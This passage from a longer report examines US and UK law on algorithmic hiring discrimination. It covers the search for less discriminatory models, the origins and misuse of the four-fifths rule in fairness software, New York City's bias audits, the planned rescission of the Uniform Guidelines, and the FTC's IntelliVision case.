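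Companies that want such evidence in advance need demographic data on their applicants. The EU's AI Act will require bias checks of high-risk hiring systems from 2 December 2027, under an amending regulation that Grazioso and colleagues cite. But according to He and colleagues, the Act's special permission to process sensitive data covers developing a system, not monitoring it after release. Asking applicants for consent is a poor substitute, because they may feel unable to refuse an employer.

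He and colleagues therefore designed a procedure in which an independent body asks for the data only after applicants know their results. The parties then compute the metrics on encrypted data, so the employer never sees anyone's answers. The approach protects applicants, but people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't, which could distort the comparison.

### The search for less discriminatory alternatives

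Technical work may be most useful at the third step of a disparate impact case. Researchers have found that developers can often train many models that are equally accurate but select different people. Changing the random starting point of training may be enough. This is called model multiplicity, and it weakens the common defence that an employer's model needs a large gap between groups to be accurate, because another model may be just as accurate with a smaller gap.

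*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) sets out the bolder conclusion that Emily Black and other scholars draw from this. They argue that if many equally good models exist, business necessity can hardly justify choosing one in particular, so the company should look for the least discriminatory one before anyone sues. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) goes further and describes such a search as an established duty in many contexts. That overstates the position under Title VII, which makes an employer liable for refusing an alternative that a claimant has shown but does not explicitly require the employer to search for one.

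#### How much room there is

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out which combinations of accuracy and disparity are mathematically possible, given the size of each group and its share of qualified people. In the hiring example, the model labels 80% of applicants correctly. A perfect model would advance 50% of the men and 25% of the women, so closing the gap entirely requires some mistakes. Advancing half of each group requires the fewest, since the model would wrongly advance 100 unqualified women but label the other 900 applicants correctly.

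A model with no gap could therefore be up to 90% accurate, and the company's model is well below that limit. But the calculation assumes that someone knows who is qualified, and the data on applicants' forms may not be enough to build a better model. Laufer and colleagues show that finding one is computationally hard in the worst case, although in their tests, generating many models at random sometimes produced one that had less disparity on new data and performed no worse.

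They also explain why accuracy and disparity figures alone can't define a less discriminatory algorithm. By the time of a trial, both sides have seen the data. A claimant could therefore propose a rule that selects exactly the people in the company's old records who had good outcomes, plus everyone in its recent applicant pool. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity among the recent applicants, but it would be useless for choosing next year's staff.

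Developers normally catch such tricks by testing a model on data they have held back, but in court there may be no such data left. Laufer and colleagues conclude that judges need a standard of reasonableness, which should take into account whether the proposed model is much more complicated than the original. Applying that standard would require the kind of judgment Wachter and colleagues found in Europe.

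#### When a company can stop looking

Companies object that a search could go on for ever, because the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. The company sets a minimum accuracy, trains models one at a time and keeps the one with the smallest gap. It stops when

$$\text{expected reduction in the gap from one more model} \le \frac{c}{b},$$

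where $c$ is the cost of training a model and $b$ is the value the company places on reducing the gap by one unit. If a model costs $100 to train and the company values each percentage point at $10,000, it can stop once the next model is likely to improve the gap by no more than a hundredth of a point.

The company can't observe that expected improvement, so Hays and colleagues derive an upper limit on it that holds with high probability, however long the company keeps searching. The company could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched hard enough. On public data about credit and housing, the gains from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases they were tiny after fewer than 10.

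These results suggest that the fear of an endless search is exaggerated, at least for models that take little compute to train. But the guarantee applies only to repeated runs of one training procedure. If the company could halve the gap by dropping the column for time out of work or by replacing managers' ratings with a better measure of performance, rerunning that procedure wouldn't show it. Hays and colleagues say their method is one part of a larger search.

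The rule also depends on $b$, the value the company places on closing the gap. The company chooses $b$, so it can set a low value and stop almost immediately. The law gives little guidance on what value would be reasonable. Hays and colleagues note that the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" for an alternative, then said in 2023 that some added cost would not rule one out.

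#### Help for claimants

In the United States, a claimant has to prove that an alternative exists, but rarely has the employer's model, its data or the money to train a competing model. To reduce that burden, Cen and colleagues derive a formula for the best combinations of error and disparity that models of a given size can achieve. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to the results, and extrapolates to a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model falls far short of the predicted best combinations, better models should exist.

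She would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data its developers used. Courts may find it easier to order an employer to disclose these than to hand over the model. But Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on synthetic data, for one measure of fairness and one of error. A judge might also reject the idea that a point on a curve is an alternative practice, since under Title VII the alternative must be one the employer refuses to adopt, and an employer can't adopt a model that doesn't exist yet. The method may be more useful earlier in a case, to persuade a judge that the employer should have to disclose more or search for an alternative itself.

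Choosing a model because it has a smaller gap raises the problem of *Ricci* again. The chosen model can apply one cut-off to everyone and ignore race and sex, but the company will have considered both when choosing it. If the company chooses before any applicant has a result, it is designing a selection procedure, which *Ricci* appears to allow. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that permission covers picking one of 60 equally accurate models because of its effect on a racial group.

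## The four-fifths rule and the disparate impact metric

A company looking for a model with a smaller gap has to decide how small the gap should be. Many developers aim for a selection rate ratio of at least 0.80. That number comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US agencies use to flag any group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

Some fairness software calls the ratio "disparate impact", so a user can mistake its value for a legal finding. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, call the ratio the "disparate impact metric" to distinguish it from the legal theory.

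### A compromise in California

Watkins and Chen trace the rule to guidelines that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for the 80% threshold, only an anecdotal account in Dan Biddle's 2006 handbook on employment testing. According to Biddle, the rule came from two compromises. Some of the people involved wanted a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. But the commission's staff had no practical way to run such tests. One group also wanted a threshold of 70% and another wanted 90%, so they settled on 80%.

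The Californians still used statistics, but the rule reduced the number of cases that called for a significance test. Nobody needed to run one if a group's rate was at least 80% of the highest.

Federal officials had a similar reason to want a simple screen. By 1974 the office supervising federal contractors was using the four-fifths rule to decide which employers to examine further. In 1978 the EEOC faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, spoke of the need to prioritize the cases with the most money at stake. That year four agencies adopted the rule in the Uniform Guidelines.

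The agencies required employers to show that a hiring test was valid for the job only if the test had an "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for a substantially lower selection rate for some group. Validation studies were technical and expensive. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that employers therefore had strong incentives to stay above the four-fifths threshold.

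In 1979 the agencies published official answers to questions about the Guidelines. They described a calculation in four steps: calculate each group's selection rate, find the highest, divide every other rate by it, and check whether any result is below 80%. In their example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 respectively. Only the ratio for American Indian applicants indicates adverse impact, because 0.80 is not below the threshold.

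The agencies added that the threshold was "not intended as a legal definition" and that deciding whether there was adverse impact was "not purely arithmetic". The Guidelines contain exceptions in both directions:

- A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged a group from applying.
- A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual set of applicants.
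- When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at results over a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere.

The rule has never bound judges. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that courts had treated it as no more than a rule of thumb, and appeals courts have agreed. In *EEOC v. Schuster Co.* (2021), a federal court in Iowa held that an employer could not defeat a disparate impact claim merely by satisfying the rule.

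Watkins and Chen, like Raghavan and Kim, are right that a ratio below 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient for disparate impact. But Watkins and Chen go a little too far when they write that only regulators use the rule, and only out of court. Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which a ratio below 80% was enough for the first step of a claim, and some judges use the rule to decide whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice.

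The rule has even less authority outside employment. The Justice Department's manual on Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes, warns that the rule does not suit every kind of disparity. Watkins and Chen note that the federal lending regulations do not mention the rule in connection with disparate impact.

### From a guideline to a formula

In 2015 Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues published "Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact", a computer science paper that turned the rule into a definition. A dataset has disparate impact, they wrote, if

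$$\frac{P(C=\text{yes} \mid X=0)}{P(C=\text{yes} \mid X=1)} \le \tau = 0.8.$$

Here $C$ is the decision, $X=1$ marks the majority group, and $X=0$ marks the minority group. Watkins and Chen reconstruct the changes that lead from the Guidelines to this formula.

| In the Guidelines | In the formula | What the change drops |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies will generally regard a low ratio as *evidence* of adverse impact | A low ratio *defines* disparate impact | The agencies' discretion, the exceptions and the rest of the legal case |
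| Selection for a job | Any favourable outcome | The employment setting |
| Each race, sex or ethnic group | Any attribute with two values | The law's list of traits, and comparisons among several groups |
| The group with the highest rate | The majority group | The rule's way of finding the best-off group |
| The employment decisions under review | The rows of one dataset | The question of who belongs in the comparison |

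The first change matters most. In a lawsuit, after a low ratio is shown, the parties argue about what caused it, whether the practice is job related and whether a better alternative exists, but the formula includes none of these questions.

Using the formula outside employment creates a different problem, because someone has to decide which outcome is favourable. Being hired usually is, but Watkins and Chen give the example of being granted bail, which does little good for a defendant who can't afford to pay it.

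Two-valued attributes can hide a disparity that affects one group. Suppose the applicants in the agencies' example include 600 Black people, 300 Hispanic people and 100 American Indians. A developer who divides everyone into white and non-white will find that the employer hired 495 of 1,000 non-white applicants, or 49.5%. That is 0.825 times the white rate, so the formula shows no disparate impact, although the ratio for American Indians is still 0.75.

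Using the majority as the reference group can reverse the result. If an employer hires 30% of the majority group and 60% of a minority, an investigator following the Guidelines divides 30 by 60, gets 0.50 and flags the gap. The formula divides 60 by 30 and gives 2.0, which is above the 0.8 threshold. The formula can therefore never flag a disadvantage to the majority, although Title VII protects majority groups too.

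Using a dataset also determines which people are compared, without anyone having to justify the choice. If an employer's reputation keeps women from applying, those women do not appear in its records. The Guidelines have an exception for that situation, but the formula cannot represent it.

Watkins and Chen's derivation omits another difference. The formula counts a ratio of exactly 0.80 as disparate impact, but in the agencies' example, Hispanic applicants have exactly that ratio and the agencies find no disparate impact. Watkins and Chen make the same mistake in their introduction, where they describe the rule as covering rates "equal to or less than" four-fifths.

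Feldman and colleagues said they had chosen the threshold for "notational convenience only". Watkins and Chen acknowledge this, and accept that mathematicians are free to define their terms. They also concede that it is hard to show that the 2015 paper caused software developers to adopt the threshold. But Feldman and colleagues' caveat applied only to the number, and their definition also used the name of a legal theory. A developer could easily copy the name and the number without the caveat.

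Watkins and Chen show that some of the metric's problems can be fixed. One option is to divide each group's rate by the highest rate, as the Guidelines do, and report the lowest result. This works for more than two groups and is how Fairlearn calculates its demographic parity ratio. For two groups, another option is to accept any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, so that it doesn't matter which group's rate is the numerator. (Their formula gives the upper limit as $1/(1-\tau)$, which would be 5; it should be $1/\tau$.) Neither fix makes the ratio a legal finding, so they want researchers to stop calling it disparate impact.

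### Three misleading ratios

The threshold can mislead even when it is used only to screen for gaps worth investigating. In the table, the two groups in each pair have the same number of applicants. The last column shows how often chance would produce a gap at least that large if both groups had the same underlying selection rate.

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Ratio | Below 0.80? | Probability by chance |
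|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | Yes | About 65% |
| 10,000 | 50% and 45% | 0.90 | No | Roughly 1 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 98% and 94% | 0.96 | No | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

In the first row, the employer selected five people from one group and three from the other. If one of those eight places had gone to the other group, each would have had four and the ratio would have been 1.00. The ratio of 0.60 is therefore almost no evidence of anything, although it looks serious. The Guidelines make an exception for small numbers for this reason, but the formula omits that exception.

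The second row is the opposite case. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference in selection rates, and 500 more people from the second group would have been selected at the first group's rate. Yet an employer who looked only at the four-fifths threshold would have no reason to investigate.

Replacing the threshold with a significance test would not solve the problem, because even a trivial gap is statistically significant in a large enough dataset. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% differ significantly at the usual 5% level, though their ratio is 0.99. Raghavan and Kim report that courts consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance, with no fixed formula for combining them.

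In the third row, the employer rejected 2% of one group and 6% of the other. Members of the second group were three times as likely to be rejected, but the selection rates are so high that their ratio is close to 1. The rule cannot flag a procedure that selects at least 80% of every group, since no group's rate can exceed 100%.

Watkins and Chen also warn that the metric changes when one counts rejections instead of selections, but they wrongly describe the new value as the reciprocal of the old one. The reciprocal of 0.96 is 1.04, while the ratio of rejection rates here is 3.

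*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) concerned the Boston police department's drug tests of officers' hair. Over eight years, about 1.3% of the tests on Black officers were positive, compared with 0.3% of those on white officers. The pass rates were therefore 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99, which is well above four-fifths. The appeals court still held that the officers had shown enough of a disparity for the first step of their claim, because the difference was statistically significant. The failure rate seems the more natural figure to compare in such a case, since an officer who failed could lose their job.

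Because the rule compares selection rates by their ratio, it is stricter for selective employers. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so the rule flags only the first. For every 1,000 Black applicants, the first process hires 5 fewer than it would at the white rate, and the second hires 170 fewer. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the more selective employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity, but they don't conclude that the other is worse, because that depends on the job and the selection procedure.

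### The threshold in fairness software

In February 2022 Watkins and Chen surveyed seven software tools that measure the fairness of models. Six of them suggested an 80% threshold.

| Tool | Name for the ratio in 2022 | Suggested 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Selection rate ratio | No |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 4/5 test | Yes |
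| Einstein (Salesforce) | Disparate impact | Yes |
| Mortgage Fairness Monitor (FairPlay AI) | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |
| H2O.ai | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |

Several of these tools had applied the 80% threshold outside hiring. One AI Fairness 360 tutorial used it for predictions of medical spending, and the Mortgage Fairness Monitor used it for home loans. Aequitas also applied it to other measures. In its sample audit, a group would pass if its false positive rate was between 80% and 125% of the reference group's, although the Guidelines do not cover error rates. Audit-AI's documentation described 80% as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

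H2O.ai's material was inconsistent. One of its papers questioned whether the threshold was relevant to other fairness measures, while a blog post introduced the rule right after a sentence about hiring, housing and public policy in general.

Watkins and Chen count more than 600,000 downloads of the four open-source tools and treat the total as a sign of how far improper legal claims might spread. The total overstates the possible spread, because about 58% of the downloads were of Fairlearn, the one tool they praise for avoiding both the legal name and the threshold. The other three had about 284,000 downloads between them, and a download doesn't show that anyone relied on the threshold.

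But leaving out the threshold did not always stop people from using it. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for suggested thresholds in Fairlearn, found none, and took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360.

Many of the tools also offered a "disparate impact remover", a method from Feldman and colleagues' paper that alters the data so that other columns no longer reveal a person's group. Watkins and Chen object that this treats changing the data until the ratio passes as the remedy for discrimination. A court or agency would want to know what caused the disparity, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a remedy will work. If a degree requirement keeps out women who could do the job, the obvious remedy is to drop the requirement, but nobody would learn that from an edited dataset.

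### A test for past decisions as a target for new models

The threshold creates further problems when developers build models to satisfy it. Raghavan and Kim start from the difference in purpose. A court compares selection rates after the fact, to decide whether a practice put real applicants at enough of a disadvantage that the employer should have to justify it. A developer who uses the same comparison in advance gives the training software a different instruction:

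$$\text{maximise accuracy}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\text{lowest group's selection rate}}{\text{highest group's selection rate}} \ge 0.8.$$

The constraint does not require the model's predictions to be accurate. A model that selects people at random will satisfy it, apart from chance variation. In the original hiring example, advancing 8 more women would raise the ratio from 0.76 to 0.80. The company could choose those 8 at random, without learning why its model rejected so many women. Choosing them because they are women would also create a legal risk.

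Whether a model passes also depends on the test data. In the version of the example that satisfied equalized odds, the model advanced 50% of the men and 35% of the women, a ratio of 0.70. If the developer adds 50 qualified women to the test data and the model advances the usual 80% of them, the women's rate rises to 40% (180 of 450) and the ratio rises to exactly 0.80, even though the model has not changed.

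Developers can produce such a result without intending to cheat. They have to guess who will apply, and a model that passes on data from New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Raghavan and Kim note that a firm therefore can't certify that its model passes in general. A regulator can't easily fix this by collecting one standard dataset, because different tools need different kinds of data, such as recorded interviews or questionnaires.

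Some tools don't have a clear group of applicants. Suppose a recruiter asks a platform for the ten best candidates among the people who have posted profiles there. Nobody has applied, so the developer could calculate selection rates among everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry, or everyone with suitable qualifications. Each choice may give a different ratio, and the developer can pick the one that makes the tool look fairest.

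Psychologists who design employment tests have also long checked selection rates in advance, but they usually weigh the results against evidence that a test predicts performance before deciding whether to change it. When software enforces the threshold automatically, it returns one model, and the developer may never learn about the alternatives or the trade-offs behind that model. Raghavan and Kim report that many firms run the tests after training, remove data that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. These firms may sincerely be trying to avoid discrimination, but this process also makes it harder for a claimant to establish the first step of a case, so a company can reduce its legal risk without doing much for applicants.

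Raghavan and Kim want to keep comparing selection rates, partly because biased labels, such as past managers' unfair ratings, cannot distort the comparison. Comparing the rates also pushes companies to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps in selection rates.

They propose adding three reports before a company deploys a model: how well its predictions match outcomes, whether they match equally well for each group, and whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in every group. A developer can calculate these at that stage because the training data include outcomes. After deployment, outcomes will be missing for the applicants the model rejects.

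This is good advice, though the additional measures have weaknesses too. They depend on the labels, so a company with biased labels could pass all three. A developer can also choose data that makes the error rates look good, just as with selection rates. Using several measures makes manipulation harder but not impossible. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge this and insist that passing an audit should not protect a company from later legal claims.

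### New York City's audits and a 2026 paper

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) explains that the audits must report selection rates and impact ratios. Under the city's rules, an impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

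That calculation follows the first three steps in the agencies' 1979 answers and omits the fourth. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.60 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. A rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim and might use the published ratio to support it.

For tools that produce scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap that harms applicants. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, each group's scores are normally distributed, and the men's average is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of men and 46% of women will score above the median, so the published ratio will be 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, however, it will interview about 6.02% of the men and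 3.98% of the women, a ratio of 0.66.

Barach's August 2026 paper shows that the confusion about the four-fifths rule persists despite the criticism. It calls the rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States. It also refers to employers that receive a "failing audit" under the New York law, although an employer can't fail the city's audit by having a low ratio. It uses the phrase "legal parity" for a target its method doesn't reach, although no ratio guarantees legality.

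The error is unfortunate because Barach addresses a real weakness of group ratios, which is that they can't show which applicants lost out. Barach's software rescores each applicant after replacing protected traits and their close substitutes with the values of an advantaged group, and flags the decision if the result changes. In one test, reviewing 5% of decisions identified 55% of the people harmed by the use of those traits.

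Barach also treats the group with the higher selection rate as the advantaged one, whether or not it is the majority, which avoids one of Feldman and colleagues' changes. But the tests used census data on income and COMPAS data on reoffending. The Guidelines would not apply to either dataset because neither records employment decisions.

### Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines

Developers still cite the 80% threshold as law, but federal agencies have begun to withdraw its source, the Uniform Guidelines. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the rules for federal hiring, was the first agency to act after that opinion. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that OPM's interim rule took effect on 31 July.

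OPM removed the Guidelines from its own regulations but kept the requirement that federal hiring procedures be job related and professionally developed. It allowed 60 days for comments, after which it could revise, withdraw or finalise the rule.

The OPM rule has little practical effect on private employers, because each of the four agencies that issued the Guidelines has its own version in federal regulations. J. J. Keller's *1607 18 citations* lists all four versions, and the other three belong to the EEOC, the Labor Department and the Justice Department. The EEOC's version matters most to private employers, since the EEOC enforces Title VII against them.

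The EEOC included the rescission among ten planned actions in its summer agenda. The law firm Seyfarth said at the time that existing requirements remained in effect until the agency took further action. *The Big Ten*, a guide to the agenda by the law firm Constangy, lists the measure as a final rule, but Law360 described the measure under White House review in October as a "proposed rescission". The difference matters because agencies normally invite comments on a proposal before they adopt a final rule. As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule.

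If the agency withdraws the document that sets out the four-fifths rule, the rule will lose its main official source for private employers. Disparate impact claims do not depend on that document, because Title VII does not mention 80% and courts already rely on other statistical tests. New York City's audits do not depend on the federal threshold either. Employers would lose a familiar figure below which they could expect an agency's attention, though that attention is already less likely under the current administration. Developers who describe 0.80 as a legal standard would be citing a withdrawn document.

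According to Constangy, the EEOC plans a separate proposal to rescind record-keeping requirements. This change could matter more to claimants. The Guidelines require employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect applicants by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has no such data, and too few of its workers come from some group, the agencies may infer that its selection process had an adverse impact. Without the requirement, employers might stop collecting the data, and a rejected applicant would then find it much harder to show any disparity, whatever threshold or statistical test a court preferred.

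## Legal terms in technical documentation

If the EEOC withdraws the Uniform Guidelines, software and documents that cite the 80% threshold will still be in use. Fiddler, which sells tools for monitoring AI models, tells its users that disparate impact is "the only legal metric available" and that other metrics are "not yet codified in US law", though neither Title VII nor the courts give the disparate impact ratio that status.

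Fiddler defines disparate impact first as a form of unintentional discrimination, and then as one group's pass rate divided by another's. This ratio measures similarity, so a model that treats two groups identically scores 1. Users could be confused when Fiddler says that, under the four-fifths rule, disparate impact "has to be greater than 80%", because in ordinary English this means that more disparate impact is required. Fiddler also takes a list of twelve "protected attributes" from the EEOC's website. The list includes harassment and retaliation, which are actions by an employer rather than personal traits that a dataset could record.

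Misused legal terms are easier to find than the damage they do. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that they have no data on how toolkits that emphasise the four-fifths rule affect communities. There is now evidence for some of the risks they describe, while others are still only plausible.

### A pass that looks like legal clearance

Suppose a dashboard only compares two selection rates, but displays "Disparate impact: pass" in green. A product manager without legal training knows that companies get sued for disparate impact, and wrongly concludes that this company can't be.

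Raghavan and Kim report that practitioners often treat the four-fifths rule as a measure of whether a tool complies with anti-discrimination law. Fairlearn's user guide page *Common fairness metrics* warns that the rule may give "an unjustified feeling of legal invulnerability". At least one employer has tried the rule as a defence, in *EEOC v. Schuster Co.*, and the court rejected it. The mistaken belief is well documented, but there is no good evidence of how often a label in software leads a company to take a legal risk it would otherwise have avoided.

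A red "fail" can also mislead a company into throwing out a test it could have justified, or into adjusting one group's scores to get a green label. Adjusting the scores could be disparate treatment.

### A number that takes the place of the analysis

Watkins and Chen also worry about companies aiming for the threshold. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They add a concern about moral hazard, which arises when someone can act carelessly or misleadingly because others suffer the consequences. A company could present a ratio above 0.80 as a certificate and avoid the expense of a proper investigation, while rejected applicants are harmed.

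Calculating the ratio takes much less work than the analysis it replaces. Watkins and Chen give the example of a compliance team that wants to know whether women are at a disadvantage in the hiring of firefighters for Brooklyn. The team has to decide whether to compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and the two comparisons may give different answers. It then has to choose a statistical test. In *Stevenson v. City & County of San Francisco* (2016), one side's expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other side's expert used a chi-square test and found a significant one. The team still has to look into the cause, the justification and the alternatives.

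Many toolkits make it easy to aim for the threshold because they include a method that edits the data until the ratio passes. Raghavan and Kim also warn of problems when developers build a model with such tests as a target. But the claim that companies then skip the rest of the analysis has so far been argued but not shown, and the metric's name may not be the cause. An employer that expected agencies to use an 80% threshold would have a reason to aim for it even if its software called the number a "selection rate ratio". Changing the name would therefore help less than removing the automatic pass mark.

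### An American threshold in British hiring software

In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published *AI tools in recruitment*, a report on its audits of companies that provide such tools. Cloisters, a London barristers' chambers, notes in *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report* that these companies usually measured bias by comparing selection rates, and "in many cases" used the four-fifths rule. Cloisters lists this as a sign that some providers still don't understand discrimination law.

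The rule does not apply in Britain, where the law on indirect discrimination sets no numerical threshold. Even if a provider tells British customers that its tool "passes" with a ratio of 0.85, a court could still find a disadvantage that the employer has to justify. The selection rates would be relevant evidence, but not whether their ratio met the rule's threshold.

Watkins and Chen had already warned that the rule was spreading to other countries, especially because toolkits emphasize it so much. The ICO's audits are good evidence that the rule has spread, but they don't establish why. Providers could also have learned it from American customers or from handbooks on employment testing.

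### A label as evidence in a lawsuit

In US litigation, each side can usually require the other to hand over relevant documents, including engineers' reports and messages. A judge could therefore read an engineer's report that a model "has disparate impact", even if the engineer only meant that its disparate impact ratio was 0.76.

Ogletree Deakins, a US law firm that advises employers, warns that an unfavourable analysis "can become an exhibit" if attorney-client privilege does not cover it. Privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. The firm adds that the same figures can now support the more serious accusation of intentional discrimination. Between December 2025 and July 2026, five federal departments removed disparate impact liability from their rules on federally funded programmes. All five said they could still use data on unequal outcomes to help prove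 intent.

Ogletree Deakins argues that a careless label can hurt an employer but cites no case in which one did. The ratio would probably matter more than the label, because a ratio of 0.76 supports a claim whatever the engineers call it. Privilege doesn't generally protect the underlying facts, so a claimant who obtained the hiring records could calculate the ratio herself. The label matters mainly because it lets her lawyer argue that the company's staff believed the model was discriminating and left it running.

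More accurate wording can keep engineers from wrongly admitting to illegal discrimination, but it can't remove a real disparity. If an employer told its engineers to avoid legal terms to hide a problem, that instruction might be more damaging evidence than the terms themselves.

### IntelliVision and "zero gender or racial bias"

The best documented legal risk comes from claiming too much. IntelliVision made face recognition software for products such as home security systems. Its website advertised "zero gender or racial bias" from late 2018 to early 2024, according to the complaint in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive business practices.

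The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support the claim. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that evaluates face recognition, had tested the company's algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 and found that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also said on its website that its algorithms lacked bias because they were trained on "millions of faces". The FTC said that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of those images.

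The FTC announced the complaint and a proposed settlement in December 2024. It finalised the order in mid-January 2025 (Faegre Drinker, *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, 2025). Under the order, IntelliVision may not claim that its face recognition lacks bias unless it has, and relies on, "competent and reliable testing". Each violation of such an order can cost a company up to $51,744. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

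The FTC accused IntelliVision of making an unsupported claim, not of having unequal error rates. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains the distinction. Ferguson did not want the case to settle what "bias" means. He wrote that some people might define it by unequal error rates, and others by the developers' intentions or by how carefully they had trained the system. But IntelliVision had not told its customers which definition it meant, so he argued that it needed evidence for every reasonable one.

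Ferguson's reasoning applies easily to both "bias" and "disparate impact," although "bias" is not a legal term in the same way. A customer who reads "no disparate impact" in a brochure could reasonably think that the ratio was above 0.80, that the groups had equal results, or that the product would survive a lawsuit. The seller might have evidence only for the ratio. This risk is limited to what a company tells customers and the public, because the same words in an engineer's private notes would not be advertising.

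The federal retreat from disparate impact has not removed this risk. In August 2026 the FTC, which Ferguson now chairs, announced that it would no longer bring disparate impact claims and loosened the terms of earlier settlements with car dealers. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, a response from the advocacy group Free Press, calls the announcement an attack on civil rights enforcement. But the FTC can still act against companies that make deceptive statements. Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) notes that in July the FTC proposed applying deception law to what companies imply about their AI models as well as what they say outright.

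The July proposal is mainly about models that slant their answers politically. Moriarty doubts that the current FTC will pursue AI companies hard, but he thinks a later one could build on the same reasoning. For now, a company whose product works worse for one group may face little risk of FTC action over the difference itself, though it could still face action for denying it.

### Fairlearn's wording policy

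Fairlearn's maintainers try to avoid these problems by choosing neutral words. Their functions have names such as "demographic parity ratio", and they don't suggest a pass mark. They also prefer "sensitive feature" to "protected attribute", because the Fairlearn guide covers groups that no statute protects.

Contributors to Fairlearn must follow its style guide, which tells them not to use "debias", "unbiased" or "solve", because these words create unrealistic expectations. It recommends "assess", "mitigate", "address" and "prioritize" instead. The guide has no explicit rule about legal terms, but that policy appears on the page about metrics and in the paper by Weerts and colleagues, which says that the documentation "avoids (mis)use of legal terminology".

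Fairlearn's metrics page explains the policy by noting that lawful systems can be unfair and that fair ones may not always be lawful. For example, many people might see separate cut-offs for men and women as a fair correction for biased scores, but such cut-offs are probably illegal in US hiring.

The maintainers don't apply the policy perfectly. The same page lists "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity, and it gets the name of *Ricci v. DeStefano* wrong. Its "equal opportunity" metric is also easy to confuse with the "equal employment opportunity" in the EEOC's name. The metric's name comes from a 2016 computer science paper. The metric compares only the share of qualified people in each group that a model selects, while the EEOC also handles harassment, pay and many other issues.

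*Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a paper for banks by staff of Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, further blurs the distinction between harms and legal violations. It includes violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in a list of fairness-related harms. A violation often harms people, but the violation and the harm are different things. Naming the statute was still useful, because a bank's developers need to know that it applies to their work.

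Leaving out a threshold has a drawback too. The data scientist who found none in Fairlearn borrowed the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360. Watkins and Chen cite only one blog post, which can't establish how common this is. But someone who has to decide whether to release a model needs some way to judge a ratio of 0.83, and will look elsewhere if the documentation doesn't provide one.

Fairlearn's page defining the ratio now has a section headed "The Four Fifths Rule: Often Misapplied". An explicit warning is probably more effective than silence, since a user looking for the number will find it. The user still has to decide how large a gap to accept. Fairlearn's advice to start from the harms that real people could suffer is sound, but following it takes much longer than copying 0.80.

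### "No disparate impact (0.83)", rewritten

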